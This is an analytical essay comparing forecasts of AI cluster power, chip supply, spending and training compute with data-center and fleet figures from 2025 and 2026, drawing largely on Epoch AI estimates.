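Turbine makers have reasons to hesitate before expanding. They expanded for a surge in demand in the early 2000s and nearly went bankrupt when it collapsed. A new factory takes 10 to 30 years to pay off at normal margins, and they are not sure AI demand will last that long. Dean and Patel answer that a couple of years of very high margins would cover the risk. Their calculation shows that the money is available, but not how soon new factories would deliver turbines.

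Under manufacturers' current plans, Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster would take five years of worldwide turbine sales. Epoch AI and EPRI's central run would take a tenth of that. The 100 GW cluster therefore requires additional turbine factories, while a 10 GW run mainly needs an early place in the order queue.

The grid can supply part of the rest. Dean and Patel note that utilities could free up 76 GW by cutting data centers' supply for a few hours a year, but even if data centers obtained all of it, it would cover only the growth from 2026 to 2028 in an optimistic AI scenario.

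### Chip supply

Money is not the main limit on chip factories either. TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, and Dean and Patel calculate that Nvidia's earnings for 2025 alone could pay for the last three years of that investment. Time is a harder limit, because an advanced factory takes four to five years, according to Epoch AI's lead-time study. A factory that makes chips for a cluster at the start of 2030 therefore needed approval by about 2025.

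Aschenbrenner thought that TSMC would have to expand at least twice as fast as its recent pace of doubling every five years. He worried that the company would not try, because it expected demand for AI chips to grow by "only" 50% a year. Dean's forecast includes a similar limit, with growth in chip production slowing to 1.25 times a year after 2027.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's stock of AI chips at around 20 million H100e in May 2026. Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster would need five times that many, and the central forecast of Epoch AI and EPRI, at about 26 million H100e, would need 1.3 times as many. Whether this is a large share of the stock in 2030 depends on growth until then:

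| Growth in the world stock from May 2026 | World stock at the start of 2030 | Share for a 26M cluster | Share for a 50M cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year, the growth in chip sales since 2024 | *540M* | *5%* | *9%* |
| 1.69x a year, Dean's rates after 2027 | *130M* | *20%* | *38%* |

Aschenbrenner's path reaches 50 million H100e at the same date. At the faster rate, a leading company could assemble either cluster without an unusual share of the world's chips. At the slower rate, Aschenbrenner's cluster would take more than a third of all AI chips in existence. The slower rate is probably too pessimistic for 2026 and 2027, when Dean expects faster growth. The faster rate requires chip factories to sustain, for almost four years, a pace that he thinks will end in two.

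According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026.

### Money and the returns to scale

Leading companies can increase their computing power faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's study of frontier companies. Taking all of it would increase their combined share by a factor of only three to five. Epoch AI concludes that continued scaling beyond that point "would require an economic transformation".

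Dean and Patel estimated in late 2025 that cloud companies were investing about $100 billion a year on behalf of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined revenue was about $20 billion. They consider $400 billion of annual revenue plausible by the end of the decade. If all 27 million software engineers in the world paid $1,000 a month for an AI agent, that alone would bring in $324 billion. Like Aschenbrenner's example of Microsoft Office subscribers, the $324 billion is an estimate of what customers could justify paying. Dean and Patel also model an "AI winter" in which investment growth collapses around 2029, just before the dates of the 2030 forecasts.

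The philosopher Toby Ord doubts the returns rather than the financing. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he expects little slowdown in AI progress during 2026 but "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Ord estimates that developers can increase the compute used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matches the compute used for pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He adds that reinforcement learning works mainly for tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that letting models work longer on each answer makes them much more expensive to use.

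Ord forecasts capabilities, not gigawatts. His view matters to the cluster forecasts because investors pay for larger clusters expecting better models. Another participant in the discussion raised OpenAI's argument that better models also bring in more revenue, which pays for the next increase. If a model is worth only as much as the human hours it replaces, doubling the length of the tasks it can do only doubles its value, which can't pay for compute that costs more than twice as much. The participant thought this comparison with human hours was too simple. Whether a $300 billion cluster makes sense depends largely on how revenue rises with capability, and nobody in the exchange had data on that.

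*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that progress would continue even if AI investment stayed at a constant share of the economy. Better algorithms would multiply effective compute by 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4, a tenfold gain every 1.6 years. If this is right, models could keep improving without larger clusters, and the power forecasts could be too high. The price per gigawatt stays about the same, so constant spending would buy about the same number of gigawatts each year.

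The following calculation shows how much a slowdown after 2027 would matter. The largest training run grows 2.6-fold each year until the start of 2028, and then the growth rate changes.

| Growth in power from 2028 | Start of 2030, from 80 MW | Start of 2030, from 150 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6x a year, as Epoch AI and EPRI expect | *9.5 GW* | *18 GW* |
| 1.64x a year, EPRI's rate for the whole industry | *3.8 GW* | *7.1 GW* |
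| None | *1.4 GW* | *2.6 GW* |

A run that grew only as fast as the industry after 2027 would still reach the lower half of the 4 to 16 GW range, or fall just short of it. No row reaches Aschenbrenner's 100 GW by 2030.

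## The forecasts against what was built in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, companies built data centers on schedule or early and spent more than Aschenbrenner and Dean expected. The largest training runs seem to be well behind the forecasts, but outsiders can observe data centers far more easily than training runs.

| Quantity | Forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster or site, 2026 | 1M H100e and 1 GW (Situational Awareness) | 1.1M H100e at one site, 1.04 GW of IT power at another |
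| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18M H100e (Dean) | 20M sold, 12–16M running |
| Leading company's fleet, average for 2025 | 1M H100e (Dean) | *0.9M* (OpenAI) |
| Yearly investment, 2026 | $500 billion (Situational Awareness), $600 billion (Dean) | $725 billion planned by four companies |
| Largest training run, February 2026 | 4e27 FLOP (Dean) | 5e26 FLOP, the largest published estimate |

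### The largest sites

The largest sites of late 2026 are close to Aschenbrenner's forecast for that year in chips, power and cost. In November, Epoch AI still ranked Colossus 2, the Memphis site of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX), as the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it in power in October, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The capacity and cost figures below for New Carlisle and Abilene come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026).

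| Site, November 2026 | H100e | IT power | Power per H100e | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1M | 946 MW | *about 850 W* | – |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | 1.02M | 824 MW | *810 W* | $31 billion |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | 0.82M | 1,037 MW | *1,270 W* | $39 billion |

New Carlisle has the most power of the three but the least computing capacity, because Amazon filled it largely with its own Trainium 2 chips, which need more power for the same speed.

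Epoch AI infers many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment and expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could have anywhere from about 740 to 1,450 MW. The ranking also depends on the kind of power. Epoch AI's default multipliers for cooling and other overhead are 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, which would put Colossus 2 ahead in facility power, at about 1,320 MW to New Carlisle's 1,240 MW. *The Third-Largest Data Center in America*, an independent count by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers and power projects, also places only these two above its third-ranked site, which has 921 MW.

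Epoch AI's supercomputer study underestimated the size of the leading system, projecting 500,000 H100e in June 2026 and 1 million a year later. Epoch AI now puts Meta's Prometheus site at 760,000 in late May 2026, and Colossus 2 passed 1 million in the second half of the year, at least six months earlier than projected.

Individual projects kept to schedule less closely than the record did. In 2025, Epoch AI listed a plan for Colossus 2 to hold 550,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, equal to 1.4 million H100e, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast the same total for that year. By November the site had about 80% of it. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, listed at 1.5 GW and 1.8 million H100e for 2026, had about 450,000 H100e in the spring, and Epoch AI now expects its completion in 2028. New Carlisle's latest expansion came in October instead of June. Abilene exceeded its plan,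 reaching 1.02 million H100e instead of 760,000. The changelog dates Abilene's last step to November 1, the date Epoch AI's database had projected months earlier, so the entry may partly reflect that schedule.

The record stayed on course despite these delays because many companies were building at once. Six different sites have held it since August 2024. Forecasting the largest site in the world is easier than forecasting any single project because only one of several builders has to be on time.

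However, Aschenbrenner forecast a training cluster, and a large site can have many users. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Cleanview's third-ranked site, in Henrico County, Virginia, has 16 buildings and at least two main tenants. Permits name Meta for five of the buildings and Microsoft for four. New Carlisle matches the forecast better because Anthropic is its only listed user.

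Situational Awareness next forecasts a single 10 GW cluster by about August 2028, which is much further from the construction plans. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks for that year is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at 2.3 GW of IT power, and the five largest planned sites, each with a different owner, would total 9.1 GW. Epoch AI includes only projects already under construction, so the list will grow, but a new 10 GW site could easily miss the date. For example, Epoch AI's timeline for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana starts in December 2024 and shows no computing capacity until January 2028.

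Anthropic forecast a 2 GW data center for a single model in 2027. Epoch AI expects the New Carlisle data center to reach 1.9 GW of IT power, or about 2.3 GW of facility power, but not until 2028.

### Chips in the world and in company fleets

Dean's 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 was a good estimate. Epoch AI counts about 20 million sold by then, but buyers need time to install them. With a one-quarter delay, about 16 million were running, and with a two-quarter delay, about 12 million.

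Dean's forecast and Epoch AI's estimates look further apart on growth rates than on totals. Dean had the stock growing 2.25 times a year, whereas Epoch AI finds growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Part of this gap comes from the starting point. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2023 add up to 1.3 million H100e, with 1.1 million from Nvidia and 0.2 million from Google. Dean had 2 million for that year, including 1.2 million from Nvidia. Most of the difference is in chips from other makers, where Dean's figure is about four times Epoch AI's, though Epoch AI's table lists only Google besides Nvidia for that year. Dean's starting stock was too high and his growth rate too low, and by the end of 2025 the two errors had roughly canceled out.

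They will soon stop cancelling out if growth continues at its recent pace. Epoch AI thinks investment plans for 2026 imply that computing capacity will double or triple, which would bring the stock to 40 to 60 million H100e by the end of the year. Dean's 40 million is at the bottom of that range.

Dean's estimates for company fleets have held up too. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 390,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Assuming a constant growth rate, it averaged 0.9 million in 2025, and Dean had estimated 1 million for the leading company. He expected an average of 4 million in 2026. If OpenAI's fleet quadruples again, as Epoch AI thinks likely, it will average about 3.8 million.

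Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for five companies. The shares in the fourth column are based on an assumed 16 million chips running worldwide.

| Company | Fleet at the end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of running chips | Dean's share, end of 2024 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74M | 1.25–2.19M | *11%* | 5% to 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 1.01–2.55M | *10%* | 6% to 16% |
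| Anthropic | 1.19M | 0.84–1.72M | *7%* | 4% to 11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 0.61–1.64M | *6%* | 4% to 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62M | 0.55–0.70M | *4%* | 2% to 12% |

All five are on or ahead of a steady path to Dean's 2027 shares, which for OpenAI gives 8% at the end of 2025. However, it is not certain that OpenAI had the largest fleet, because Google DeepMind's interval extends well above OpenAI's estimate.

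Dean also assumed that SpaceXAI would use all its own chips, but in 2026 the company agreed to rent Anthropic all of the first Colossus data center, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic can therefore expand its fleet quickly without any new construction, by renting chips at sites that other companies designed and filled.

### Spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Aschenbrenner had forecast $500 billion for AI worldwide and Dean $600 billion. The comparison is rough because the four companies also build warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, and their total leaves out every other buyer of AI chips. If 70% of their money went to AI, they alone would match Aschenbrenner's world total. Epoch AI expects all AI investment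 to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion during 2026, which is twice Aschenbrenner's figure and well above Dean's.

Dean's forecast was closer at the company level. He forecast that the leading company's computing costs would be $16 billion in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president has testified that it will spend about $50 billion in 2026.

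The extra investment did not buy proportionally more computing power than Dean forecast. He assumed a total cost of $20,000 per H100e in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost about $31,000 per H100e and New Carlisle $48,000, and Epoch AI (2026) puts the completed Colossus 2 at $58 billion for 1.8 million H100e, or $32,000 each. Rents for AI chips have also risen by about 30% in 2026 because of strong demand. The industry overshot the spending forecasts partly because each unit of computing power cost at least 50% more than Dean expected.

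### The June 2025 check of Situational Awareness

A June 2025 forum post made the first systematic comparison of Aschenbrenner's numbers with public data. Its writer used Aschenbrenner's growth rates to calculate a mid-2025 value for each forecast, then looked for the actual figure in company statements, press reports and Epoch AI's database.

| Quantity | Value on the line, mid-2025 | What the post found |
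|---|---|---|
| Yearly AI investment | $300 billion | About $320 billion planned by four companies |
| AI chips shipped in a year | 15–20 million | 12–16 million |
| Largest cluster training one model | 300,000 H100e, 0.3 GW | 100,000–150,000 H100e, about 0.15 GW |
| Leading company's AI revenue, early 2025 | $10 billion a year | $13 billion (Microsoft) |

The post concluded that the forecasts were broadly on track, but that the largest single cluster was behind and revenue was growing too slowly to reach the $20 billion to $40 billion expected for December 2025. The post was slightly too pessimistic about revenue, since OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion around the end of that year.

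New Carlisle reached 300,000 H100e in the same month, matching Aschenbrenner's cluster forecast almost to the week, but the post found no company that acknowledged training one model on that many chips. This gap between the size of clusters and the number of chips used to train a single model has since become clearer.

The post's result for training compute depends on when the trend line starts. The post started it at GPT-4's release in March 2023, which put the expected value for February 2025 at about 1.9e26 FLOP. Grok 3, released that month, used about 4e26 FLOP, twice the expected value, while estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were below it. Aschenbrenner's own starting date, August 2022, puts the line at 3.7e26 FLOP in February 2025. By that measure, Grok 3 was on schedule rather than ahead, and every other model was further behind than the post reported.

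### Training compute

AI companies seldom disclose how much computation they used to train a model, and Epoch AI has limited data on closed models released after early 2025. The largest published estimate is about 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Dean expected the leading company to finish a model with 1e27 FLOP by May 2025 and another with 4e27 by February 2026. The Grok 4 estimate is half of the first figure and an eighth of the second. Aschenbrenner forecast a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 by August 2026, which would be about 2e27 FLOP, four times the Grok 4 estimate.

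The AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion about its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), finding compute growth mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess was that no company had used more compute on one model than OpenAI did on GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it stressed that its uncertainty was "extremely wide". Averaged by category, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The average over individual predictions was higher, at 75%, because 7 of the 15 were about compute.

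OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, even though it was the better model. By 2025, pre-training was so large that each further gain took a lot of compute, while post-training with reinforcement learning was still small and brought big improvements for little compute. Developers needed many experiments to learn how to scale up post-training, and experiments run faster on a smaller model. With rivals releasing new models every few months, OpenAI could get a better product sooner by applying a lot of post-training to a modest model than by doing the same with one the size of GPT-4.5.

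Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, a developer who wants further gains has to enlarge both. According to the AI Futures Project, outsiders commonly guess that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all build on the same pre-trained model, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If they are right, OpenAI released new flagship models for well over a year without a larger pre-training run.

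The evidence for 2026 includes Dylan Patel's estimate that Anthropic pre-trained Mythos in about two months on less than 200 MW. At the power per H100e of Abilene or New Carlisle, 200 MW would run between 160,000 and 250,000 H100e. At 35% utilization, these would perform 3e26 to 4.5e26 FLOP in two months, about the training compute of Grok 3. If pre-training was 40% of the total, as Dean assumed for 2026, the whole model, including post-training, took 7e26 to 1.1e27 FLOP, less than a third of what Dean expected by February.

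The joint forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI fits this estimate better, since its central growth rate gives about 210 MW at the start of 2026. But Patel's figure is one estimate of one run, and a company could have done a much larger run without disclosing it.

### How developers divide their computing power

Companies have had enough chips for much larger training runs than they have performed, but have mostly used them for something else. Colossus 2, for example, has 1.1 million H100e. A company that had it to itself could perform 3.3e27 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilization, nearly seven times the estimate for Grok 4.

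According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between serving users and research and development in 2025. In 2024 research and development had the larger share, but most of that went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other AI companies.

Dean assumed a very different division. In his model, the leading company uses 40% of its fleet for training runs in 2025, 20% for generating training data, 5% for research experiments and 30% for serving users. Experiments reach 35% of the fleet only at the end of 2027, but by Epoch AI's figures they were already above that share before the scenario began.

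| Use of OpenAI's 2025 fleet | Share | Training compute available (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | *8.5e27* |
| All training runs, on Dean's assumption | 40% | *3.4e27* |
| All final training runs, on Epoch AI's evidence | under 25% | *under 2.1e27* |
| One run the size of Grok 4 | *6%* | 5e26 |

The first row is the computing from an average fleet of 0.9 million H100e running all year at 30% utilization. The third assumes that experiments took more than half of research computing in 2025, as they had in 2024. OpenAI also trained several models that year, so its largest run would have received only part of that amount. Some of the disagreement may come from labeling, since one account could count a large trial run that never becomes a product as training and the other could count it as an experiment.

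Commercial demand also discourages large training runs. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A chip that serves paying customers earns money immediately, while a chip used for training may not earn any for months, if ever. Because computing power is scarce, a company that lengthens or enlarges a run has to turn users away or slow its research.

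A smaller obstacle is that a fleet is spread over many sites. New Carlisle held only about 40% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. A developer can quadruple its fleet through many contracts for moderately large sites, but a single training run grows only if one site grows or the developer can train across several.

A developer could quickly close much of the gap by giving its next model a larger share of the fleet, so the small runs of 2025 are weak evidence against large ones in 2027 or 2028. They are stronger evidence against any forecast that multiplies a fleet by a fixed share for training, as Dean's does. Safety concerns also delayed runs at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, without shrinking either company's fleet. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28 and announced a broader pause in September. Anthropic suspended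 its riskier training environments for several weeks.
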